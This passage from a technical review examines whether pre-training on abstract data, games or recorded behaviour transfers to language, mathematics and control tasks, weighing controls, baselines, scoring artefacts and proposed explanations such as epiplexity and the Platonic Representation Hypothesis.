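The second control kept the same weight values but shuffled their positions. For example, shuffling a small matrix with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.0, −0.6) might give (−0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.0). Any unusually large weights remain, but they now connect different inputs and outputs.

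The researchers trained both versions directly on the loops. Both learned somewhat better than a network with ordinary random weights, but neither came close to the intact stack-trained network, particularly on the longer chains. The size of the weights therefore explains only part of the gain, and the rest depends on how the weights are arranged.

This does not prove that the network had learned a procedure for following steps, because a good arrangement could also make many tasks easier to learn. The researchers ran these controls only on the loops, with no text in between, so the controls do not show how much the size of the weights contributed to the gains on real questions.

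Lee and colleagues ran similar controls on web text with a 400-million-parameter model. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 17.83, and training on cellular automata first lowered it to 16.32. Random weights with the same statistics as the automata-trained network gave 17.77, which is 4% of that improvement. The formula for "mimetic" weights, which had matched a bracket warm-up on ImageNet, gave almost no improvement on text, with a perplexity of 17.81.

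Studies differ on which layers hold the useful structure. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network after the automata phase, resetting the attention layers hurt performance most, while keeping the feed-forward layers made the model worse on web text. Jiang and colleagues, who trained on list operations first, found that keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best for web text, cutting the text needed from 55% to 42% of the usual amount. Which layers are useful may depend on the kind of abstract data.

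### Choosing the generator

Abstract training can help or harm, depending on the choice of algorithm. Jiang and colleagues showed this with tiny two-layer networks, which they trained on abstract data and then directly on simple tasks. In the first task, the network received 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of one symbol. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| First training data | Recalling a partner | Sorting numbers | Addition with digits reversed |
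|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 82.7 | 76.4 |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3 | 56.3 | 35.7 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 |
| A one-dimensional cellular automaton | 10.5 | 76.9 | 91.1 |

Training first on brackets let the network almost solve the recall task but made it worse at the other two. Training first on the stack made it much worse at sorting, though it later helped with chains of facts. Some of these averages cover large differences between seeds. The stack's recall score, for example, has a spread of 39 points over ten runs. Shuffling the symbols within the abstract data that worked best for recall reduced accuracy to 10.3%, about the same as with no first phase.

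Shinnick and colleagues chose the stack because it had done well in earlier work and their own first experiments. On the loops, pre-training on the stack led to faster learning than pre-training on any other abstract data they tried. Someone with a different target would have to search again, and the loss on text would be a poor guide, since it was almost the same for the stack and the queue. A reliable comparison would require pre-training and fine-tuning a separate model for each candidate. That is practical at 135 million parameters, but much less practical for the models in general use, which train on trillions of tokens.

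## Training on games, testing on mathematics and language

Brief training on simulated stacks and cellular automata, which contain no words, can help a network learn language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Offline Reinforcement Learning Help Natural Language Understanding?*, reversed the Wikipedia experiment by pre-training on recorded behaviour, such as a robot walking, and testing on English. In 2025, two other groups trained existing language models to play simple games and then tested them on mathematics. They reported much larger gains, but their models had already learned a good deal of mathematics before this training.

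### From recorded behaviour to English

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a separate three-layer transformer on each of 11 D4RL datasets. Nine of the datasets recorded Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah at three levels of skill, and two recorded movement through mazes. The researchers kept each network's transformer layers and fine-tuned it on six language tasks, each with two possible answers. They compared these networks with one that started from random weights and one pre-trained on the same Wikipedia collection that Reid and colleagues used. The third column shows the average result for the 11 behaviour-trained networks.

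| Task | Random weights | Recorded behaviour | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST2) | 79.9 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 69.9 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 77.0 | 77.7 | 78.6 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 61.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Does a sentence follow once a pronoun is replaced? (WNLI) | 47.6 | 52.1 | 51.6 |
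| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 48.9 | 51.5 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

Pre-training on behaviour raised the average by 0.7 points, compared with 3.3 for Wikipedia. Nine of the 11 networks beat random weights (eight, according to the paper's text). The other two had trained on the random movements of Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

Even the 0.7-point gain is doubtful. It comes from WNLI and RTE, where guessing scores about 50% and the network with random weights scored slightly less. The WNLI scores are consistent with a test of only 71 questions, in which case a single answer is worth 1.4 points. Pre-training on behaviour lowered the average score on the other four tasks by 0.7 points.

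The researchers also shuffled the order of the steps in the recordings and the order of returns, states and actions. This lowered the average from 65.4 to 64.5 for one Walker2d dataset and raised it from 65.8 to 66.0 for a maze. The same maze data, unshuffled, had given 65.4 in the main experiment, so repeat runs can differ by 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the order of the data can matter, but differences this small are weak evidence for that.

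### A language model that plays against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with language models already trained on text. The model receives the rules and state of a game as text, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a move. It plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck), and a resource-trading game. It receives a reward only at the end of each game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

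Some roles are easier to win than others, so the training program compares each result with the recent average for that role:

A = R − b

Here R is the reward, b is its running average for that game and role, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the moves. If the first player has been averaging 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 updates, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

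After 400 updates, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. Six cover mathematics, from school level to competitions, and the other two are GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The table shows averages over all eight. The middle column is for the model trained to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
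|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gain for Qwen3-4B-Base is not due to chance, since three seeds gave 44.5 with a spread of only 0.5. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, took this model to 43.4 on its own. Reinforcement learning on a standard set of mathematics problems took it to 46.0, so Kuhn poker produced more than three-quarters of the improvement that mathematics did. That is impressive, but it may mean that neither kind of training was mainly teaching mathematics.

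The results of combining the two strengthen that suspicion. Training on games alone raised the average by 10.5 points, and training on mathematics alone raised it by 12.0. Training on games and then mathematics raised it by 12.5, while the reverse order raised it by about 14. If poker and mathematics problems had taught different things, the combined gain should have been closer to the sum of the separate gains, unless the small model was already near its limit.

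### A hand of poker and an equation

Kuhn poker uses a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card, and the third card stays hidden. If one player bets another chip, the other can fold and lose the first chip, or match the bet and compare cards.

Suppose the model holds the jack and its opponent bets. The jack cannot win, so the expected results are

match the bet: 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2 chips

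fold: −1 chip

Folding is better. With the queen, the better choice depends on p, the probability that the opponent is bluffing with the jack. Matching the bet is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 chips, which is better than folding when p is above 1/4.

Liu and colleagues set such a hand beside the model's work on a mathematics problem, which involves whole numbers m and n in the equation

m² + 2 · 3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

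The model tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At n = 3, the equation becomes m² + 54 = 15m, which gives m = 6 or m = 9. At n = 4, it has no whole-number solution. In both the hand and the equation, the model lists the possible cases and works through them one at a time. (A complete solution also has to rule out all larger values of n, which trying values cannot do.)

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for three such habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, working case by case appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, calculating expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and spotting patterns in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. They attribute the gain in mathematics to these habits.

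The counts show that the model used the same habits in both places, but not that it learned them from poker. A model trained on mathematics problems might use them just as often, and the study doesn't report how often one would. A habit can also appear without helping. In the study's example of expected values carrying over, the model has to find the average product of numbers drawn without replacement from a fixed set, and it wrongly multiplies their averages. This fails because drawing one number changes which numbers are left. If the set is 1 and 3, each draw averages 2, but the product is always 3, not 4.

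*Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up to SPIRAL, makes the related criticism that players often win by using facts about the game that don't help elsewhere, such as that a king beats a queen. It therefore gives extra weight to games in which the model reasons more abstractly.

### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 grid, and the model has to identify the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it receives two views of an object and has to determine whether the object has turned 90 or 180 degrees. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for the right format.

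After training on both games, the model's average on three sets of mathematics questions with pictures rose from 47.7 to 50.6. Its geometry average rose from 44.8 to 57.1, and its average on questions about scenes of simple 3D objects from 54.9 to 81.7. Xie and colleagues also trained several versions on Snake alone:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | 3D scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
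| Rewards for correct moves, with reasoning instructions | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Rewards for correct moves, without the instructions | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Rewards for randomly chosen moves | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Imitation instead of rewards | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning instructions, which were advice on how to think about the game. One was to find the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance, |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|. For example, a snake with its head at (2, 3) is 5 + 2 = 7 moves from an apple at (7, 5). This is coordinate geometry, so the training included some mathematics. Without the instructions, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points, but the geometry score by 5.3.

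Xie and colleagues suggest that the games build skills in spatial reasoning and planning. Snake helped more than Rotation with questions about coordinates, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. Specific skills that the games and the questions share would explain this pattern better than a general improvement in reasoning would.

Several models that other groups had trained on mathematics or reasoning data scored about as high on 3D scenes, so the large gain there is not specific to games. The claimed 28.7-point lead in geometry over one of these models, MM-Eureka, comes from a single test on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8%. The untrained model scored 45.6% on that test, so the scoring program probably failed to read MM-Eureka's answers. MM-Eureka was ahead on the other geometry test, 53.1 to 51.0.

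### Better mathematics from random rewards

Training on games may have helped these models use reasoning they had already learned, without teaching them any new reasoning. A language model was trained on a vast amount of mathematics, and it may be able to solve problems that it usually gets wrong because it answers too soon or picks a poor method. If so, any training that makes it use its better methods more often would raise its score, whether the training problems were equations, poker hands or something meaningless.

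In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. In the study's first version, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the answer's format.

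They traced the effect to a limit in the training method on how much a single update can change the probability of a piece of text. Typically, the new probability can be at most 1.2 times the old one. A word with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a word at 0.9 can rise to 1, because its limit would be 1.08. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to solve problems by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. SPIRAL used the same limit.

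Random rewards often failed with models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in pre-training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave reliable gains.

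However, contamination cannot be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model too, on two kinds of logic puzzle. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced each training question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, and rewarded answers at random. They then tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. In the best of 32 runs, OLMo 2's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%.

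That best run is far from typical. In a related experiment, Mao and colleagues gave two stages of the same model the same answers and random rewards. The earlier stage came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused data. With one set of answers, the later stage reached 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier stage. The gain from random rewards thus depended on what the model had already learned.

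### How far the game studies answer this

Several of SPIRAL's results fit the same explanation. The gains were largest for base models, which had little or no training in how to answer questions, and small for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model, which had already had such training. But Liu and colleagues argue that their gains are not the effect Shao and colleagues found, because the choice of opponent mattered. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 33.4 after playing Kuhn poker against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, just below its starting point, and 29.6 after playing against a Mistral model. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random.

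The results with Gemini and Mistral as opponents are good evidence against the claim that any reward improves mathematics. The model practised the same game in the same format and came to win most of its games against Gemini, yet its mathematics did not improve. The random opponent is a weaker test because a win still rewards the moves that led to it, so the rewards are not truly random. That run also collapsed, so it gives little evidence of what a stable one would have achieved.

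Xie and colleagues ran the proper control for the content of the training by rewarding randomly chosen moves in Snake. The mathematics score barely changed, so correct rewards were necessary for the improvement with that model and that game. But neither study shows that the model gained a new ability, because correct rewards may just bring out an existing one more reliably.

To test whether games matter, researchers can replace them with another kind of reasoning practice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had Qwen3-4B-Base imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on equal amounts of different material. These are averages over 13 benchmarks:

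| What the small model imitated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 |
| Play of the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Reasoning on problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Play of a larger, computer-generated collection of games | 62.5 |

The three original games did no better than ordinary reasoning data. Most of the gain seems to come from copying how the larger model reasons, regardless of the subject. The larger collection added about 2 points, which may be a real benefit of variety. A further round of self-play raised the score to 64.9.

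*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever of four subjects it trained on, though mathematics gave the best final score and puzzles the smallest gain. But logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the model trained on logic or puzzles. This suggests that the model has unused mathematical ability that many kinds of training bring out. If each subject taught general reasoning, the logic and puzzle scores should have risen too.

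### Where the model writes its answer

Some of these gains may reflect changes in answer format rather than better answers. A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and many such programs look first for a box, which is mathematical markup around the answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with the usual programs but 4.0 with a program that also read answers outside the box, so 82% of the measured gain came from the models moving their answers into the box.

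Lyu did not test SPIRAL, but the same thing could have happened there. When SPIRAL's training failed, the model wrote only a boxed "bet", so it was putting its poker moves in the same kind of box. Two of SPIRAL's benchmarks are multiple choice, and Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.5 and 11.3 points on them. The risk is probably lower for its mathematics scores. On open-ended mathematics, Lyu's models boxed nearly all their answers even before training, and almost none of the gain came from format. The effect also nearly vanished for a 32-billion-parameter model trained differently.

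The prompt also affects the starting score. In an essay on several of these studies, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least outperform the original model prompted with a few solved examples, since adding examples requires no training. Liu and colleagues used such examples for the untrained Qwen models on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, but they do not mark any mathematics score as using them.

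### Gains and losses in other domains

The clearest recent gain comes from logic puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles after its pre-training. The share of very hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The puzzles contained no mathematics problems, so the gain cannot come from practising them at that stage, though the pre-training data did include mathematics. The improvement may be smaller when the model gets only one attempt at each problem.

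In *ChessArena* (2025), models trained on chess improved on logic puzzles and on a mathematics competition, but training them to imitate chess reasoning could lower their scores on coding tests. Adding chess to the reinforcement learning stage may also have slightly lowered the mathematics score.

Narrow training can do harm when a strategy that works on one task is wrong for another. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one of six kinds of visual task and tested them on all six. Training on general cognitive tasks helped most widely, while training on geometry helped least and lowered some scores on other tasks. Training on one multi-turn game seldom helped much with another, and training on a game about crossing a frozen lake made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

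Whether training on one task improves performance on others can depend on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

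## The proposed mechanisms compared across the cases

Researchers have proposed five general explanations for distant transfer, and the experiments support different ones in different cases. Training on poker seems to have improved some language models' mathematics by bringing out ability they already had. That cannot explain why training on random symbols made a network better at controlling simulated bodies, because that network started from random weights.

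### Five explanations and what they predict

- **Relevant knowledge:** the first body of data contains facts or methods that the task needs. If so, data without that content should not help, and scrambling the vocabulary should remove the gain.
- **Familiar format:** the network has practised reading or writing in the form that the task uses, such as Python. The gain should disappear when the same problem comes in another form.
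- **Reusable computation:** pre-training builds general procedures into the weights, such as copying a symbol, looking back a fixed distance or tracking a changing state. Meaningless data should help if it exercises the right procedure, and similar data that exercises a different one should not.
- **An easier starting point:** pre-training leaves weights that later training can adjust more easily. Many kinds of data should then work about equally well, and careful tuning of the from-scratch baseline should shrink the gain.
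- **Structure common to all natural data:** text, images and behaviour come from the same world, so learning one should partly prepare a network for the others. Natural data should work better than artificial data.

In the table, "likely" means that a control or comparison supports the explanation, and "unlikely" means that the evidence or the set-up counts against it. "Possible" means that no experiment has settled the matter.

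| Case | Knowledge | Format | Computation | Easier start | Common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia or random symbols, then simulated walking | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Language-model weights, then images | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Language-model weights, then household tasks in scrambled words | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
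| Rewards from a manual, then Atari | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Codex writing scripts as graphs | Possible | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Source code, then mathematics | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A simulated stack, then chains of facts | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, in part | Unlikely |
| Cellular automata, then web text | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
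| Games, then mathematics, in trained language models | Likely, from earlier training | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

Knowledge from the pre-training data is a good explanation for the benefit only where the network or its reward can use the content. For example, a model can learn to answer questions about slopes by training on programs that calculate the slope of a line. The explanation fails for walking, where pre-training on sequences without any facts helped more than pre-training on Wikipedia.

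Format accounts for most of Codex's lead in ordering the steps of a script, since the lead nearly vanished when both models answered in text. Format cannot explain the gains in experiments that gave the network new input and output layers, because nothing in the old format remained.

The other three explanations are harder to tell apart. A procedure stored in the weights is also a starting point for training, and a model might use the same procedure for text and images because both describe the same world.

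### Writing good starting weights by hand

If pre-training helps only by supplying better starting weights, a formula might supply them with less computation. Trockman and Kolter tested this in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023). They looked for simple patterns in the attention weights of trained transformers, particularly image models, and gave new networks the same patterns before training.

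The main pattern concerns how strongly one position attends to another. For positions with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the score is, leaving out a scaling factor,

score = xᵢᵀ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · xⱼ

where W_Q produces the queries and W_K the keys. With ordinary random weights, the product W_Q · W_Kᵀ is noise, so the score has little to do with whether the two vectors are alike. Trockman and Kolter made the product close to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The score is then roughly xᵢ · xⱼ, which is high for similar vectors. A position with the vector (1, 0), for example, gives a score of 1 to itself, 0.8 to a position with (0.8, 0.6) and 0 to one with (0, 1).

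They also set the product of the two matrices that carry information between positions close to the negative identity. These changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by several points without pre-training data.

In later comparisons, mimetic weights matched a warm-up on brackets on ImageNet, but on web text they gave almost none of the improvement that cellular automata did. An easier starting point of this kind may explain much of the benefit for images, but the benefit for language seems to depend on something that mimetic weights don't provide.

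The formula also shows why it is hard to separate a starting point from a computation. A network that attends to similar vectors can already carry out a simple procedure, finding matching items. It still has to learn what to do with a match, such as following it to another item and then to a third. Working with a stack gives practice in that kind of multi-step processing.

### Why random symbols helped when a queue did not

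The results for walking and multi-step questions conflict most sharply. Pre-training on independent random symbols improved the Decision Transformer at walking, but on multi-step questions only pre-training on the stack helped, and pre-training on the queue made performance worse. If any brief pre-training made weights easier to adjust, the queue should have helped too.

The results for CQL, the method with small networks and no attention, are the best evidence that learned structure did not cause the gains in walking. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* varied the predictability of the invented world used to pre-train CQL, which then trained on real recordings.

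| First training for CQL | How much there was to learn | Average walking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0 |
| Next state often predictable (temperature 0.01) | Most | 79.4 |
| Next state barely predictable (temperature 1) | Little | 84.9 |
| Independent states and actions | Almost nothing | 83.7 |

The most predictable data helped least. In a separate set of runs, pre-training on reproducing the input raised the average from 78.6 to 79.4, while pre-training on independent states and actions raised it to 83.6. A network can learn to copy its input almost perfectly, so copying should have helped more if the gain came from reusable computation. Each setting used only one pre-training run, so the exact order is uncertain.

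Part of the benefit came from steadier training. On the medium-expert recordings of Hopper, CQL without pre-training averaged 110.8 at its best but 59.3 at the end. With pre-training on the invented world, it averaged 111.3 at its best and 90.2 at the end. Both versions learned to control Hopper about equally well, but the pre-trained one lost less of that ability later. On HalfCheetah, pre-training also raised the best score, from 48.2 to 85.3, so steadier training does not explain all of the benefit.

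Weak baselines explain some of the walking result. Training the Decision Transformer for 20,000 more updates on the recordings gained 1.9 points, just over half of the 3.6 points gained from 20,000 updates of pre-training on independent symbols. More updates did not help CQL, but the researchers used its default settings without tuning them. Better settings might have prevented the late decline on Hopper without pre-training.

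Shinnick and colleagues tuned their text-only baseline much more carefully. Their networks also trained on billions of tokens of text after the stack or queue task and before the questions. Training on text is itself a form of pre-training, so by then the baseline may have had little to gain from an easier starting point.

But a strong baseline doesn't fully explain the queue's poor results, because the queue also did poorly when the network went from it to the loops of symbols without training on text in between. On those loops, random weights matched in size to the stack-trained ones kept a small part of the benefit, so an easier starting point helped a little. The queue may have done harm by teaching the network a shortcut that it then had to unlearn.

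The target tasks also require different things of a network. In Takagi's test, GPT-2 learned Hopper from the current step alone, while following a chain of facts requires using one answer to find the next. Random symbols cannot give practice at that, and when Hu and colleagues trained a network on random numbers before web text, the loss rose slightly.

Both differences probably matter. Almost anything that steadies training improves results in simulated walking, and weak baselines make the improvement look larger, while answering multi-step questions depends on a particular computation. A direct test would be to pre-train walking networks on the stack and the queue and compare them with a carefully tuned network. If both kinds of data helped equally, the easier starting point would better explain the gains in walking.

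### How much a network can learn from data

If structure matters for some tasks, a measure of the structure in a dataset could help researchers choose what to train on. Two standard measures are poorly suited to this. Shannon entropy measures unpredictability, so it is highest for pure noise. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, so it is low for the output of a cellular automaton with simple rules, even if its patterns are complicated.

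Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on how much computing the learner can do. Imagine the shortest way to describe some data using a model that runs within a fixed computing budget:

total description = the model + what the model fails to predict

The length of the first part is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". The second part is noise that a learner with that budget can't predict. A good random-number generator is a short program, but its output counts as noise because no practical learner can discover the program from the output.

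A rough estimate comes from the training curve. It adds up how far the loss is above its final level, over all the tokens:

epiplexity ≈ Σₜ (Lₜ − L_final)

Suppose a network trains on a million tokens, and its loss averages 6 over the first quarter, 5 over the second and 4 over the remaining half. The loss is on average 2 above its final level for the first 250,000 tokens and 1 above it for the next 250,000, so the sum is 250,000 × 2 + 250,000 × 1 = 750,000. For the independent symbols and the Markov chain from the walking experiments, the loss can hardly fall, so the sum is very small.

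Finzi and colleagues argue that structure in a model's weights can be useful far from the original data. Their example is induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Training on uniformly shuffled pixels does not build such structure. They also report that epiplexity helps explain why pre-training on text transfers more broadly than pre-training on images.

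This account fits the abstract sequences fairly well. A cellular automaton follows simple rules that can produce moving shapes, and a learner that cannot simulate every step has to learn how those shapes behave. It can therefore learn more than the rules contain. The account also explains why a longer memory did not improve the Markov chain, since the added complexity was effectively noise to a small network with so little data.

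Epiplexity does not explain the walking results. Wikipedia has far more learnable structure than the Markov chain, yet the chain helped more, and CQL did worst with the most predictable data. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether a given task can use it. Similarly, a high value for both the stack and the queue would not show which one prepares a network for chains of facts.

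### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

The best-known statement of the common-structure explanation is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, the shadows stand for training data, such as photographs and sentences.

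They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also work out an idealized case in which a network learns which observations occur close together. The similarity between two observations then approaches, apart from a constant,

K(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

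Suppose forks and plates each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, the similarity is ln 5, or about 1.6. When every event has exactly one picture and one description, two things appear together in pictures as often as their names appear together in text, so both networks learn the same similarities. Colours are a real example. Their co-occurrence in text and in images gives roughly the same arrangement, which resembles human perception.

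One practical implication is that sentences should help train a vision model, and images should help train a language model. Huh and colleagues cite the frozen GPT-2 experiments among the evidence that text models capture patterns in other kinds of data. This evidence is weaker than it first looked, because a better learning rate reversed the ranking of frozen and fully trained networks.

Their own evidence comes from pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair, they found the 10 nearest images according to a vision model and the 10 nearest captions according to a language model, then counted the overlap:

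agreement = (number of pairs on both lists) / 10

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs, chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with large differences still to explain.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement between vision and language models depends heavily on the size of the collection. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so both models' lists of nearest neighbours include those. In a large one, the vision model's list can contain cars in the same pose, while the language model's contains captions about the same make of car. With one pair of models, agreement fell from 0.135 for 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 for 15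 million. It stayed stable when the length of the lists was set to 1% of the collection's size. They concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that agreement rose with better language models, but that this rise levelled off for recent ones.

A second criticism is that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when their vectors are unrelated. Deeper networks have a similar advantage because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one, for example, gives 288 scores to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images and captions so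 that they no longer matched, and measured how high the scores rose by chance.

After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data lost most of their trend towards convergence, but lists of nearest neighbours still agreed more than expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues argue that this agreement is also coarse, because the 10 nearest neighbours out of about 1,000 mostly reflect broad categories.

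Later work has added a different kind of support. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the internal vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce it, and does the same for the classes in an image classifier. A rotation fitted on some of the words approximately matched one model's vectors to another's, including for words left out of the fitting. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

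Even strong convergence would explain only some cases of distant transfer. These comparisons use networks already trained on their own data, so they do not test whether one network's weights help another learn faster. The hypothesis could explain why text helps with images, but brackets, which do not describe the world, produced gains of similar size. For walking, random symbols did better than Wikipedia, and the image-trained iGPT failed completely, though gradient clipping may have contributed. Huh and colleagues expect convergence mainly in networks that perform many tasks well, and note that robotics has not yet shown it to the same degree.

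### Why gains shrink when target data is plentiful

Whatever causes the transfer, its size depends on how much data the target task provides. The power law from Hernandez and colleagues shows how much. It gives the "effective data transferred", D_T, which is the amount of Python that pre-training on text saves:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. The constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

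With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is about 774 and D_F^α about 9.68. This gives

D_T = 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pre-training is therefore worth about 475 times the Python used in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues marked the same case on their graph at about 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. The next table repeats the calculation with more Python.

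| Python used in fine-tuning, characters | Additional Python that pre-training is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 494 million | 1.6 |

Each tenfold increase in Python data raises the amount pre-training saves by only about half. Each additional character also lowers the loss by less as data accumulates. This fits the walking experiments, where pre-training helped most when recordings were scarce.

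A larger network gains more from the same pre-training. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as increasing the fine-tuning data a hundredfold.

The choice of pre-training data also matters. Hernandez and colleagues pre-trained networks on an equal mixture of text and code in languages other than Python, which gave k = 210,000 and α = 0.096. With this mixture, D_T would rise from 142 million characters to about 545 million in the first row of the table, but would only about double in the last row. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a smaller α means the pre-training and fine-tuning data are closer together.

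The researchers added a known amount of Python to the pre-training text to check whether stray Python already in it explained the gain. Without any fine-tuning, their larger text-trained models had predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If stray programs were the cause, adding another 0.3% should have doubled this effective amount, but it rose 4.5-fold. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the rest of the text. Some of it could still come from relevant knowledge, since Python programs contain English comments and names.

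The formula applies only when target data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it to cases with at most a tenth of the Python needed to get within about 1% of the best possible loss, so the last row of the table may lie outside its range. The formula also can't represent harm from pre-training, because D_T is always positive. Yet networks with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python.

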